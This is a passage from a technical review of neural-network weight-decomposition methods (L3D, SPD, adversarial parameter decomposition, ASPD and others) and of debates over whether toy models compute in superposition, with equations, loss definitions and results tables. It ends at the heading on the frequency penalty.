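L3D works much like a sparse autoencoder with gradients as its data. V_in measures how strongly each direction matters, TopK keeps the largest 10% of these measurements across a batch, and the columns of V_out are the directions. L3D stores the directions in low-rank form to save memory. The reconstruction error is the length of q − q̂ divided by the length of q.

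| Network or block | Number of directions | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 5 | 19% |
| Ten inputs mixed into ten outputs through five hidden units | 10 | 6.4% |
| Squares of five inputs, four hidden layers | 5 | 32% |
| One attention block of TinyStories-8M, a small language model | 100 | 40% |
| One convolutional block of MobileNetV3-small, an image classifier | 100 | 23% |

The second model is harder than the pentagon in one respect, because its mechanisms share weights. L3D still found one direction for each input, and the coefficients that Chrisman and colleagues read off these directions explained 92% of the variance in the true coefficients. In another model, whose 30 inputs were active in groups of five, L3D found a direction for each group. Part of the 32% error on the squares comes from the settings, because keeping 10% of five directions allows only half a direction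 per input on average.

In the language model, many directions affected recognisable predictions. One mattered most after "Thank", where the model predicts "you", and another after "Once upon", where it predicts "a". The team selected its highlighted examples, but also judged most of the full set interpretable. The image classifier's directions were harder to interpret, and 40% went unused.

L3D finds weight directions that change a behaviour, which is not quite the same as finding the part of the weights responsible for it. Its directions needn't add up to the weights, and a direction and its opposite are interchangeable. L3D also relies on gradients, which describe only the effects of small changes, but in the toy models, moving the weights a long way along one direction still mostly affected the right outputs. Chrisman and colleagues suspect that gradients work so well because large networks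 have more parameters than they need, and that this might not hold for networks trained in other ways.

An earlier method by Michael Matena and Colin Raffel also uses local information. Bushnaq and colleagues describe it as applying non-negative factorisation to each example's Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the network's predictions are to each pair of weights.

### SPD on small transformers

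*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) decomposed an induction head. Neither APD nor SPD had been tried on attention before. The model containing the head has two attention layers with one head each and no MLPs. It takes a 64-token sequence in which a special token appears at a random position and again at the end, and must predict the token that followed the first appearance.

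Christensen and Smith added a small attention layer to SPD's importance predictor so that it can take a token's position and the surrounding tokens into account. The original predictor must give two occurrences of the same word with the same activation the same importance, even if the network relies on only one of them.

SPD recovered the two expected steps, with a previous-token head in the first layer and an induction head in the second. It needed only one subcomponent for each of the first layer's query, key and value matrices, and one for each of the second layer's query and key matrices. The second layer's value matrix, which copies the answer, used 11 subcomponents in total and about five at a time, presumably because one direction can't clearly distinguish 128 possible tokens.

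The masked model's outputs were almost identical to the original's, but the divergence between their attention patterns was 0.385 in the first layer, compared with 0.002 in the second. The training loss covered only the final prediction, so attention at positions that don't affect that prediction could change without increasing the loss.

Christensen and Smith then applied SPD to GPT-2 small, using only two sentences: "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". With so little data, SPD can build a new, smaller circuit out of weights that the original model doesn't use on these sentences. To discourage this, they added losses computed with a random selection of layers replaced by masked versions and the others left intact, so that a new circuit can't rely on every layer being available.

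The result had 96 active subcomponents. In the first MLP layer, two were active only for Kobe Bryant's name and one only for "Woods". Removing them from the original weights sharply lowered the probability of the correct sport and had little effect on 100 other factual sentences. The model could still complete "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods", so the edit affected the link from athlete to sport but not the reverse.

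### Decomposing for chosen inputs

Two sentences don't constrain the pieces much. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) point out that activations on a few prompts cover only a small part of activation space, so the pieces can do anything outside that part without affecting the losses. When they decomposed a 12-layer transformer on two prompts in this way, removing any of the pieces disrupted the model's predictions on some ordinary text. This doesn't contradict the GPT-2 result, which concerned three directions and a list of simple facts, but it suggests that list was an easy test.

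Their alternative, targeted parameter decomposition, trains on the chosen inputs and on general text at the same time. It splits each matrix into rank-one subcomponents and one unrestricted catch-all, which is what remains after subtracting the subcomponents from the matrix. On the chosen inputs, training ablates the catch-all as damagingly as possible, so the subcomponents have to produce the output without it. On general text, the catch-all stays fully on. The importance penalty applies to both kinds of text, which pushes any mechanism that the chosen inputs don't need into the catch-all.

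The main test used CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. For the four-layer model, the method found 1,638 subcomponents using about 7% of the computation of the full VPD decomposition, which found 9,972. With these 1,638 subcomponents alone, the model's predictions stayed fairly close to the original's on CSS (a divergence of about 0.6) but were much further from them on every other language tested (2 or more).

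Vigouroux and Sharkey also raise a problem that affects SPD and VPD. If a network does the same job in two ways, one of them may be enough to preserve the output, so a decomposition that minimises the number of active pieces could miss the other.

### Perpendicular pieces with a new ordering

Other researchers keep standard factorisations and use data to decide which pieces matter. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) apply singular value decomposition to the matrices of each attention head and MLP, with the biases included. They then learn a mask between 0 and 1 for every singular direction. The training loss rewards small masks and penalises changes in the model's predictions on one task. Where a mask is below 1, they replace the masked-out portion with activations from a slightly altered prompt instead of zeros.

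One task Ahmad and colleagues studied is completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Earlier work had identified "name mover" heads that copy the right name. Ahmad and colleagues found that only a few singular directions within these heads contributed much, and that one head could contain several overlapping functions. This supports the view that heads are not the right units for analysis. But the method uses the same masks for a whole task, and it is still limited by singular value decomposition in how many pieces it can find.

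A different ordering comes from curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends when the weights move in some direction. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, collect the inputs to a matrix and the gradients at its output, and find the principal directions of each. They then write the matrix as

W = Σ_i,j C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, with C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j

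where the v's come from the inputs and the u's from the gradients. The curvature of each rank-one piece is approximately the product of its two directions' eigenvalues. Mechanisms that many inputs share should have high average curvature. Those that serve only a few inputs should look flat on average, even if they matter a great deal to those few.

Removing the flatter pieces from two MLP matrices in each of three layers of the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open language model, reduced its word-for-word recitation of memorised training passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. The model kept 95–106% of its performance on logical reasoning, 74–86% on recalling facts and 66–74% on arithmetic. In one example, it reasoned correctly through a word problem but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

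Merullo and colleagues' method therefore separated the weights by broad kinds of behaviour, but not by individual mechanisms. Ordinary singular value decomposition did about as well as their curvature method at suppressing recitation in this model, at 3.0%, but the curvature method was better at suppressing memorised quotations in a smaller model.

### Sparse factors and vocabulary directions

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a weight matrix by the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, so that each rank-one piece reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The algorithm uses a small sample of activations to determine where accuracy matters most.

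On one MLP matrix of GPT-2 small, this took a few thousand tokens, compared with about a million for transcoders and a modified VPD at similar accuracy. It also needed fewer connections to reproduce the model's behaviour on four tasks, and the advantage held for a model with 27 billion parameters. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, the errors built up, and they had to retrain the nonzero values to reduce the loss from 3.90 to 3.44.

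Counting connections favours a method designed to have few, although Yan and colleagues report that the method often needed fewer pieces too. A more basic concern is that rotating the residual stream would change which pieces have few connections to it without affecting the model's behaviour.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) introduces ROTATE, which decomposes the weight vector of one MLP neuron without using any data. ROTATE multiplies the vector by the matrix that scores every token in the vocabulary. It then learns rotations that separate the vector into parts with a single meaning each, guided by kurtosis, a measure of how far a few scores stand out from the rest. These parts described the neurons' behaviour more faithfully and completely than parts from sparse autoencoders. ROTATE can split a polysemantic neuron, but because it works on one neuron at a time,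 it doesn't look for mechanisms spread over many of them.

### Tying weights to activation features

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, combine weight decomposition with a sparse autoencoder. Their method, ASPD, pairs each rank-one piece of a matrix with one latent, and the piece is on exactly when the latent is on. Training requires the latents to reconstruct the model's activations and the active pieces to reproduce the matrix's output:

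ŷ = Σ_c g_c (v_c · x) u_c

where g_c is 1 or 0. The comparison takes place at the matrix itself, so the training signal doesn't have to travel through the rest of the network as it does in SPD and VPD.

Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of three language models. To measure interpretability, they gave a language model four pieces of text that activated a component and one that activated a different component, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

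| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Transcoder, treated as a weight decomposition | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |

VPD did no better than chance on the two larger models. This result may understate its performance, because a rival team ran it on one matrix, while its developers had used it on all the matrices of a much smaller model at once. But Yan and colleagues also had trouble with VPD on single matrices. They left its original version out of their comparison of circuits because it never became accurate enough.

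The table measures whether people could understand the pieces, but gives little evidence about whether the network computes with them. ASPD drops the requirements that the pieces sum to the original weights and that the output stay nearly the same when any combination of inactive pieces is ablated. Cao and colleagues tested both requirements and left them out because the effects were mixed or negative. Without them, ASPD is open to the same objection as transcoders, which are a special case of its formula.

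## Whether the test models compute in superposition, 2025 to 2026

Showing that weight decomposition can handle computation in superposition requires testing it on networks that compute that way. The APD and SPD teams both used the compressed-computation model, which seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. In 2025, a group that included one of the model's designers concluded that it probably does not compute in superposition. In July 2026, two researchers reported a change to its training that does seem to make it compute in superposition.

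### What theory predicts

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, designed a network for a task they call universal AND. The network receives m on-off inputs, of which at most s are on at once. For every pair of inputs, it must give 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. With one neuron per pair, this takes m(m − 1)/2 neurons.

In their design, each neuron reads a small random subset of the inputs and outputs

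ReLU(sum of its inputs − 1)

so it is active whenever at least two of its inputs are on. To find out whether A and B are both on, one averages the neurons that read both. Suppose there are 20 such neurons and one of them also reads C. If only A and B are on, the average is 1. If only A and C are on, just one of the 20 neurons is active, so the average is 0.05 instead of 0.

Hänni and colleagues proved that for any fixed s and error ε, and for large enough m, a layer of width

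d = O( log⁸ m / ε² )

is enough to read every AND to within ε on every allowed input. The O means "up to a constant factor". The saving is enormous for very large m, but it may not appear at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸ m, in base 2, is about 25 billion for a million inputs. An error of 0.1 multiplies that by 100, which gives more neurons than the 500 billion pairs if the constant factor is close to one.

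Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random weights also makes every AND readable. Being able to read a function off a network's neurons therefore doesn't show that training put it there or that later layers use it. Training may also find a different arrangement from the one in the proof. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies the universal-AND task in a one-layer toy model, describes dense circuits instead of small subsets.

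Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, extended the theory from logic gates to whole small networks. Some of their error calculations were wrong, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* corrects them. Suppose T circuits of width d share a network of width D, with at most z circuits active at a time. The largest number that fits is

T_max = Õ( D² / (z² d²) )

where the tilde means that the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. With D = 1,000, d = 10 and one active circuit, this gives 10,000 circuits, while giving each circuit its own neurons would allow only 100. A circuit has d² weights per layer and the network has D², so the number of weights sets the limit.

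Adler and Shavit (2024) proved a similar limit in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. For a broad class of tasks, computing m′ features requires at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons and m′ log m′ parameters. Universal AND can use fewer neurons because this bound covers whole families of tasks, where the weights must also encode which task the network performs.

In the designs of Hänni and colleagues and *Circuits in Superposition 2*, each function uses a small fraction of the neurons, each neuron serves many functions, and any two functions share few neurons. This arrangement is harder to maintain in deeper networks because signals from active circuits leak into inactive ones, whose weights are still present, and become noise in the next layer. *Circuits in Superposition 2* therefore warns that the largest errors first appear in the second layer, so they do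 not occur in a one-layer toy model.

*Rotations in Superposition* tested the corrected theory with hand-written weights and found that it worked when T(d/D)² was below 0.004. The circuits have to share neurons only if T is greater than D/d. Meeting both conditions requires a network more than 250 times as wide as each circuit, which leaves little room for superposition in a network small enough for a laptop.

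### The mixing matrix

The compressed-computation model must output x + ReLU(x). Its 1,000-dimensional residual stream supplies x, and its neurons supply the ReLUs. W_E is the matrix whose columns are the fixed random unit vectors that link the inputs and outputs to the stream.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, which follows a 2025 forum post, showed that the neurons have a second job. The random vectors overlap slightly, so the stream delivers W_EᵀW_E x instead of x. To make up the difference, the neurons must produce

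ReLU(x) + M x, with M = I − W_Eᵀ W_E

Suppose only input 7 is on, with a value of 1. The stream contributes exactly 1 to output 7 and stray values, typically about 0.03 in size, to the other 99 outputs. The neurons must add another 1 to output 7 and cancel the stray values. Bhagat and colleagues call M the mixing matrix because it mixes other inputs into each neuron-layer target.

The main evidence for computation in superposition was the model's low error. A naive network could compute 50 of the 100 ReLUs perfectly and ignore the rest. An ignored ReLU has an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is active, so the naive network's average over all 100 is 0.083. The trained model reached about 0.06. If it did so by computing the ReLUs in superposition, it should still beat the naive network when M is zero and only the ReLUs remain.

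Bhagat and colleagues trained models with different versions of M. The models beat the naive loss on sparse inputs when M was random, but not when it was zero. A random symmetric M reproduced the original results almost exactly. They then varied the size of M's entries from 0 to 0.08. The loss fell as the entries grew to about 0.03, then rose.

The noise might still have helped training reach a good solution that works without it. To test this, they took a model trained with a nonzero M and continued training it with M = 0. Its loss immediately returned to the naive level, so the advantage depended on M itself.

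The weights support the same conclusion. The directions that the neurons read and write lie mostly in a 50-dimensional subspace determined by M, and the entries of W_out W_in closely follow those of M. W_in also has few negative entries. Bhagat and colleagues therefore built another network without training it. They factorised M into two matrices, only one of which had to be non-negative, and used that one as W_in. This semi-non-negative factorisation (semi-NMF) contains no information about the ReLU functions, yet the resulting network beat the naive loss for a range of sizes of M.

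The trained model still had a lower loss and sparser weights than the semi-NMF network, so Bhagat and colleagues have only partly explained it. Shi and colleagues note that the published curves come from single runs without error bars. The naive loss of 0.083 is exact only when M is zero, so the comparisons at other values are rougher. The results with M = 0 are the strongest evidence that the original model's advantage did not come from computing extra ReLUs.

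This weakens the evidence for APD and SPD, because the compressed-computation models were the only ones in those experiments whose mechanisms shared neurons. The decompositions could still be correct, since their pieces largely matched how the trained model uses its neurons. Bhagat and colleagues studied the one-layer model, but similar doubts apply to the two- and three-layer versions because they have the same kind of random embedding.

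The result also matters for how to decompose the model's second matrix, which APD split into 100 pieces and SPD treated as one mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues had cited the fit between SPD's decomposition and unpublished theory about computation in superposition as evidence for SPD. That fit is weaker evidence if the model doesn't compute in superposition.

### Training with a fourth-power loss

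Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, changed the task by removing the residual connection, which makes the target exactly ReLU(x). They also replaced the squared error with the fourth power of the error, known as L4 loss, at Bushnaq's suggestion.

The higher power penalises large errors more. One output with an error of 1 and 100 outputs with errors of 0.1 both give a sum of squares of 1, but the sum of fourth powers is 1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. A network trained this way should therefore tend to compute every function approximately, rather than half of them perfectly and the rest not at all.

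The trained networks behaved as expected. To measure how evenly the errors were spread across the 100 functions, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim divided their standard deviation by their mean. A network with no error on half the functions and equal errors on the other half scores 1. Training with squared error gave 0.999, while raising the error to the power of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 or 8 gave between 0.028 and 0.046. Removing the residual connection was therefore not enough to spread the errors evenly, and powers other than the fourth also worked.

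The network works as follows:

1. Each input strongly activates its own set of five to seven neurons, which the researchers call its codeword. Its weights to these neurons average 0.34, and its weights to the others average −0.02.
2. When the input is positive, ReLU removes the small negative values and leaves only the codeword active. When the input is negative, the codeword neurons are off and the other neurons receive only a weak signal.
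3. The output matrix reads each function mainly from the same neurons. It is nearly a scaled pseudoinverse of W_in, which is the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that has none.

Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords, so an active input also affects the outputs of other inputs that share its neurons. The network limits this interference by making every output too small, with an average slope of 0.81 instead of 1.

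To test whether the codewords identify the inputs, the researchers moved the activations that one input produced to another input's codeword neurons. For every pair they tested, the largest output then corresponded to the second input. They also rebuilt the network from a list of codewords and three numbers: one weight for neurons in the codeword, one for all other neurons, and a scale for the pseudoinverse.

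| Network | L4 loss, relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained network | 1.00 |
| Three numbers, trained network's codewords | 1.13 |
| Three numbers, designed codewords with little overlap | 1.12 |
| Three numbers, random codewords | 1.90 |
| 50 functions computed exactly, constant offset for the rest | about 26 |
| 50 functions computed exactly, the rest ignored | about 28 |
| Random network | about 56 |

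This result is good evidence for computation in superposition. The network has no mixing matrix to exploit, its error is low on twice as many functions as it has neurons, and the researchers can explain most of its performance by how functions share neurons. The solution resembles the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues, although their proof is for on-off inputs and this network handles continuous ones. The researchers can't fully explain why the weights within a codeword vary.

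The model has only one layer, so it avoids the noise that *Circuits in Superposition 2* predicts will be the main difficulty. It also has to be trained on the fourth power of the error, a loss that developers don't use for language models. When trained on squared error, the same network learns only half of its functions. The result shows that training can produce computation in superposition, but gives little indication of how often it does so in language models.

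The network provides the missing test for weight decomposition, and researchers now mostly understand its mechanism. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to run APD and SPD on it but reported no results in July 2026. The methods' success on the original model doesn't guarantee success on this one.

### How many pieces a matrix can have

In a related dispute, a critic argued in the forum discussion of the method by Bushnaq and colleagues that SPD can't split an n × m matrix into more live subcomponents than the larger of n and m. A subcomponent is live if it matters on a reasonable share of inputs. If the critic is right, SPD could not explain an MLP that handles 500 concepts with 100 inputs, 200 neurons and 100 outputs.

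The published toy results stay within the critic's limit. The pentagon model has five subcomponents, equal to the larger dimension of its 2 × 5 matrix. The compressed-computation model has 100, far fewer than the 1,000 inputs of its first matrix. One of SPD's designers agreed that no toy model in the SPD experiments exceeded the limit, but was confident that the method could exceed it.

The critic also thought that the 100 subcomponents were too easy to find. Even if 100 linearly independent vectors in a 1,000-dimensional stream overlap, there are 100 reading directions that each respond to only one input. The designer answered that the trained network might not learn those exact directions, and that the circuits would interfere anyway because they share 50 neurons. But the designer conceded that overlaps as small as this model's were unlikely to matter much for reading the inputs.

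When there are more features than input dimensions, no set of reading directions can separate them all perfectly, so switching on one feature produces small responses in the subcomponents for others. If the matrix's output goes straight to the network's output, ablating those responses changes the result. If a ReLU comes next, it may remove the small responses, as it does in the pentagon's readout, so SPD can ablate the unused subcomponents without changing the network's output. The designer therefore expected SPD to find many pieces in a matrix followed by a nonlinearity, as long as the network uses the matrix for many different computations.

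The critic accepted that this might let SPD usefully decompose the first matrix of an MLP, but not the second. In a transformer, the second matrix writes to the residual stream, which carries its result to the final output without another neuron nonlinearity. The critic expected SPD to return the whole second matrix as one block and considered this a failure, because a useful decomposition would have a separate group of subcomponents for the result of each computation.

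The designer thought one block would usually be the right answer. Writing each circuit's result through its own piece of the second matrix adds a lot of noise, so a network that computes in superposition will often work better if it applies one linear transformation to all its neurons. The designer had assumed the opposite in *Circuits in Superposition* and later accepted a correction. On this view, the separate computations should show up in the first matrix.

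The two sides thus disagree about what a good decomposition would contain and how many pieces SPD can find. One example near the end of the discussion was an MLP that recognises more familiar pairs of consecutive tokens than the residual stream has dimensions. The designer first expected one subcomponent of the first matrix for each pair, which would exceed the critic's limit if there were also more pairs than neurons.

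The designer accepts that a network can't have more circuits than weights. For a 50 × 50 matrix, this higher limit allows up to 2,500 linearly independent pieces instead of 50. The designer had also decomposed a matrix from a tiny language model and found far more live subcomponents than the matrix's larger dimension, but called the result very preliminary. The later VPD decomposition of the four-layer language model offers more evidence on the number of live subcomponents.

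Decomposing the main L4 network would not settle the question, because its first matrix has 100 inputs and 50 outputs, and the expected number of subcomponents is 100. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also trained a version that compresses the 100 inputs into 50 dimensions, making the first matrix 50 × 50. Finding 100 live subcomponents there would exceed the critic's limit. That version spreads its errors less evenly, with a score of 0.20, and the researchers haven't checked whether it uses the same codewords.

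## Adversarial Parameter Decomposition, April 2026

In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published adversarial parameter decomposition and used it to split the weights of the four-layer language model. They call it VPD, from "adVersarial", because they had already used the abbreviation APD for an earlier method. VPD keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents, causal importances and random masks. Its two main additions are a search for the masks that do the most damage and a penalty on subcomponents that are important too often.

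The team added the search because random masks had missed serious faults. When they trained a decomposition without it, they could find masks on supposedly unimportant subcomponents that made the model's predictions worse than random predictions.

### One step of training

VPD decomposes 24 matrices, six in each layer: the query, key, value and output matrices of attention and the two MLP matrices. It leaves out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into token scores, so it covers about 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters. Each training step goes as follows:

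1. Run the original model on 64 passages of 512 tokens each, and record the input to every matrix.
2. From these inputs, predict the causal importance of every subcomponent at every token.
3. Run the model with random masks, and measure how far its predictions move. The measure is KL divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions.
4. Search for masks that move the predictions as far as possible, and run the model with those.
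5. Adjust the subcomponents and the importance predictor to lower five losses.

SPD's subcomponents add up to the original matrix only approximately. VPD makes the sum exact by treating whatever is missing from matrix l as an extra piece, the remainder:

Δ_l = W_l − Σ_c u_l,c v_l,cᵀ

The remainder has a causal importance of zero by definition, so training can ablate it by any amount on any input. Anything the model needs must therefore move into the subcomponents. With a mask m for each piece, the matrix becomes

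W′_l = Σ_c m_l,c u_l,c v_l,cᵀ + m_l,Δ Δ_l

The masks differ from token to token, so the model in effect uses different weights at each position in the text.

VPD starts with 38,912 subcomponents, and the unneeded ones fade during training. The value and output matrices start with 1,024 each, more than their 768 dimensions. The query and key matrices start with 512 each, too few to add up to a matrix of rank 768, so part of any full-rank query or key matrix must stay in the remainder.

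### Predicting importance with a transformer

VPD uses one transformer to compute the importances of all subcomponents, whereas SPD trained a small network for each one. The transformer takes the inputs to all 24 matrices (27,648 numbers per token), passes them through eight layers, and outputs 38,912 importances. These dimensions give it roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

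Unlike the language model, this transformer can also use later tokens. That is useful for attention, where a key at one token may matter only because a later token attends to it.

VPD also corrects a flaw in SPD, whose importances could fall slightly below zero and produce negative masks. Bushnaq and colleagues found that negative masks made training unstable and caused much of the false splitting that SPD produced when its importance loss was too strong.

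### Searching for damaging masks

Both kinds of mask use SPD's formula, m = g + (1 − g) r, but VPD sets r differently for each. It draws r at random for the random masks and uses gradient ascent for the adversarial ones. In gradient ascent, it calculates how the divergence changes with each r, moves every r in the direction that increases the divergence, and clips it to the range from 0 to 1. If g = 1, the mask is always 1, so the adversarial masks can increase the divergence only through pieces whose predicted importance, g, is below 1.

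A thorough search on every batch would take too many runs of the model. VPD therefore keeps the values of r from one batch to the next and improves them with three gradient steps each time, but this search could get stuck in a poor local optimum. To evaluate a finished decomposition, the team runs new searches with more steps.

VPD also keeps the random masks, because they stop training from stalling early and from improving the worst case while making the average worse. For both kinds of mask, VPD picks a random number of matrices at each token and masks only those. This replaces SPD's separate loss for masking one matrix at a time, which needed an extra run of the model for each matrix.

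### The five losses

Write f(x, W) for the model's predictions on input x, D for KL divergence, B for the number of passages in a batch, T for the number of tokens in each and N for the number of weights. Let s_l,c be the sum of gᵖ over all tokens in the batch, which is roughly the number of times subcomponent c of matrix l is important. The losses are

L_adversarial = max over r of D( f(x, W), f(x, W′) )

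L_stochastic = D( f(x, W), f(x, W′) ), with r random

L_importance = (1/BT) Σ_l Σ_c s_l,c

L_frequency = (1/BT) Σ_l Σ_c s_l,c log₂(1 + s_l,c)

L_remainder = (1/N) Σ_l Σ_i,j (Δ_l,ij)²

and training minimises

0.5 L_adversarial + 0.5 L_stochastic + 0.0002 L_importance + 0.0001 L_frequency + 10⁷ L_remainder

The adversarial and stochastic losses promote mechanistic faithfulness, and the importance loss promotes minimality. The frequency loss favours simplicity, which the rank-one form already partly enforces. The remainder loss keeps Δ small, because Δ can have any rank and so could hide a complicated computation. In theory this loss is unnecessary because the masks already ablate Δ, but the other losses never reach zero in practice.

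The power p falls steadily from 2 to 0.4 over the run. With p = 2, an importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to s, but with p = 0.4 it adds 0.40. The loss is therefore easy to minimise at the start of training and close to a count of the important pieces by the end.

The run took 400,000 steps and used 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as were used to train the language model. The settings that usually need the most tuning are the weight on the importance loss and the two learning rates, one for the decomposition and one for the adversarial search. Researchers can judge these settings without knowing the true mechanisms by checking how many pieces are active and how well the output is preserved under a new adversarial search.

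### Why every combination of ablations matters

Mechanistic faithfulness applies APD's strict test for inactive components to subcomponents. Goodfire, the company where half of the team works, writes in its short *Paper Summary* that one should be able to remove an unneeded subcomponent "(or not!)" without hurting performance. Bushnaq and colleagues give two cases in which a bad decomposition would pass a simpler test that removes all the unimportant subcomponents together.

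In one case, two pieces cancel each other, like the 3 and −3 in the earlier split of a weight of 1. Removing both doesn't change the output, but removing only one does, so both are important under the stricter definition. Random masks gave an average squared error of 1.5 in that example. The adversarial search would keep the 3 and remove the −3, for a squared error of 9.

Training can avoid that error by raising both importances to 1, but this increases the importance loss on every input where the pair has an effect. It can also avoid the error by shrinking both pieces to zero, which leaves their sum unchanged and doesn't increase the importance loss. The stricter requirement therefore favors removing meaningless pairs.

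The other case is a decomposition that memorises the data. It is an extreme version of the specialist networks that Braun and colleagues described for APD, with one specialist per input. Each input x gets an invented component θ_x that gives the right output on x by itself and has an importance of 1 on x and 0 on all other inputs. As before, one last component, with an importance of 0 everywhere, makes the sum equal to the original weights. Every output is correct, but one can build all the invented components without looking inside the network.

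For example, suppose a network adds two numbers, so its weights are (1, 1). The data contain only the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 2), for which the correct outputs are 2 and 3. Let component A be (2, 0) and component B be (3, 0), which leaves (−4, 1) for the last component.

| Components in use | Combined weights | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | (1, 1) | 2 | 3 |
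| A only | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| B only | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| A and B | (5, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| A and the last component | (−2, 1) | −1 | 0 |

A alone is correct on the first input, and B alone is correct on the second. But neither uses the second number in an input, so they don't explain how the network adds. They also fail on new inputs. For (3, 1), the network gives 4, while A gives 6 and B gives 9.

The stricter requirement rules this out. On the input (1, 1), B is supposed to be unimportant, so switching it on alongside A should not change the output, but the output changes from 2 to 5.

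Bushnaq and colleagues report that they could easily get almost perfect results by training the important pieces to reproduce the output on their own. They left this objective out of the training loss because such results wouldn't show that the pieces captured more of the model's computation.

### Combining explanations of single inputs

An explanation of one prediction is of limited use if it can't be joined to explanations of others. Suppose the set of components S₁ explains the output on input x₁, and S₂ explains the output on x₂. If unimportant components really are removable in any combination, adding S₂ to S₁ does no harm on x₁, and the reverse holds on x₂:

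f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ and S₂ together)

f(x₂ | S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₁ and S₂ together)

One set of weights then works for both inputs. The memorised components fail here too, since A and B together give 5 on both inputs. Researchers could then combine the explanations for a whole behaviour, such as closing brackets, and then for broader and broader kinds of text, until they had covered the entire model.

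This only guarantees that the combined components still produce the right outputs. Researchers must still work out what the components do and how they interact. The guarantee also depends on how closely the decomposition meets the requirement, and Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure whether theirs is robust enough for its components to be combined in this way.

### How much robustness to demand

A network that computes in superposition can't be expected to be completely robust. In the designs in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, every inactive circuit adds a little noise to the active ones. The noise stays small because the contributions are unrelated and mostly cancel.

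Suppose the active circuit contributes 1 to an output, and 1,000 inactive circuits each add either 0.01 or −0.01 at random. With all of them on, the noise is typically about 0.3. An unrestricted search could remove only the circuits with negative contributions, which would raise the noise to about 5, five times the active circuit's contribution. To prevent that, VPD would have to count hundreds of inactive circuits as important, and its description would no longer be short.

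The team therefore limits how closely the search can fit any one input. When they evaluate a decomposition, the search must use the same values of r for every passage in a batch. The noise has different signs on different inputs, so values that exploit it on one passage should have little effect on the others. A fault that appears on many inputs will still show up. Training is similarly protected because the values of r carry over to the next batch while the text changes.

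Bushnaq and colleagues justify this by how people would use a decomposition. Suppose someone wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology by removing the subcomponents that are important only in biological text. This mask is very unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated passage, and if it did, only the model's output on that passage would be wrong. But if the decomposition had a systematic fault, the same edit could damage the model's output on a lot of text unrelated to biology.

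The paper acknowledges that it has no fully satisfying rule for how much robustness is enough. It suggests asking which ablations someone might realistically perform and on which inputs. It also acknowledges that the inactive circuits in this example are slightly involved, so leaving them out gives a description that is only mostly faithful.

That seems a sensible standard for editing a model. It gives weaker support to claims that nothing related to deception takes part in a given circuit, the kind of claim Elhage and colleagues hoped for, because a subcomponent with an importance of zero may still have some effect. One possible improvement is to predict a cut-off for each subcomponent instead of a single importance. A reader could then choose between a short, rough description and a longer, more accurate one.

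### Rank-one pieces with two jobs

A rank-one matrix can still hold more than one mechanism. Suppose circuits A and B write to the same direction u but read different directions. Their sum also has rank one:

u v_Aᵀ + u v_Bᵀ = u (v_A + v_B)ᵀ

The importance loss doesn't favor separating two circuits that are never active together, because an input that uses either circuit has one important subcomponent whether or not the circuits share it. The team saw signs of this in some of their decompositions, where a subcomponent served two unrelated computations, one when the input pointed along v and the other when it pointed the opposite way.

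*Ping Pong Computation in Superposition*, a 2025 post by Alex Gibson, gives a clear theoretical example. Gibson divides a layer of D neurons into D/d blocks of d neurons and assigns each circuit a pair of blocks, i and j. The input starts in block i. In the next layer, a large negative bias turns off every block except j, so only the weights from i to j matter. The signal then returns to block i and continues to alternate between the two blocks. At each step, the designer can freely choose the d × d weights between them.

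There are (D/d)² pairs of blocks, so (D/d)² circuits fit without error if only one runs at a time. Extra neurons are needed to record which pair is in use. Gibson tested a one-layer version of a similar design with 16,384 random circuits of width 8. It used 1,024 neurons for the blocks and 256 for the record. Giving every circuit its own neurons would have taken 131,072.

Bushnaq and colleagues consider a version with 64 rank-one circuits in layers of width 21. The circuits form groups of eight that start from or end at the same neuron. Eight circuits that start from neuron i all read that neuron and write to different targets, so their sum is one rank-one matrix that reads neuron i and writes to all eight targets. That matrix is important whenever any of the eight circuits is active. With the importance loss alone, VPD could therefore stop at eight pieces that each combine eight circuits,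 without ever finding the 64 individual circuits.

### The frequency penalty

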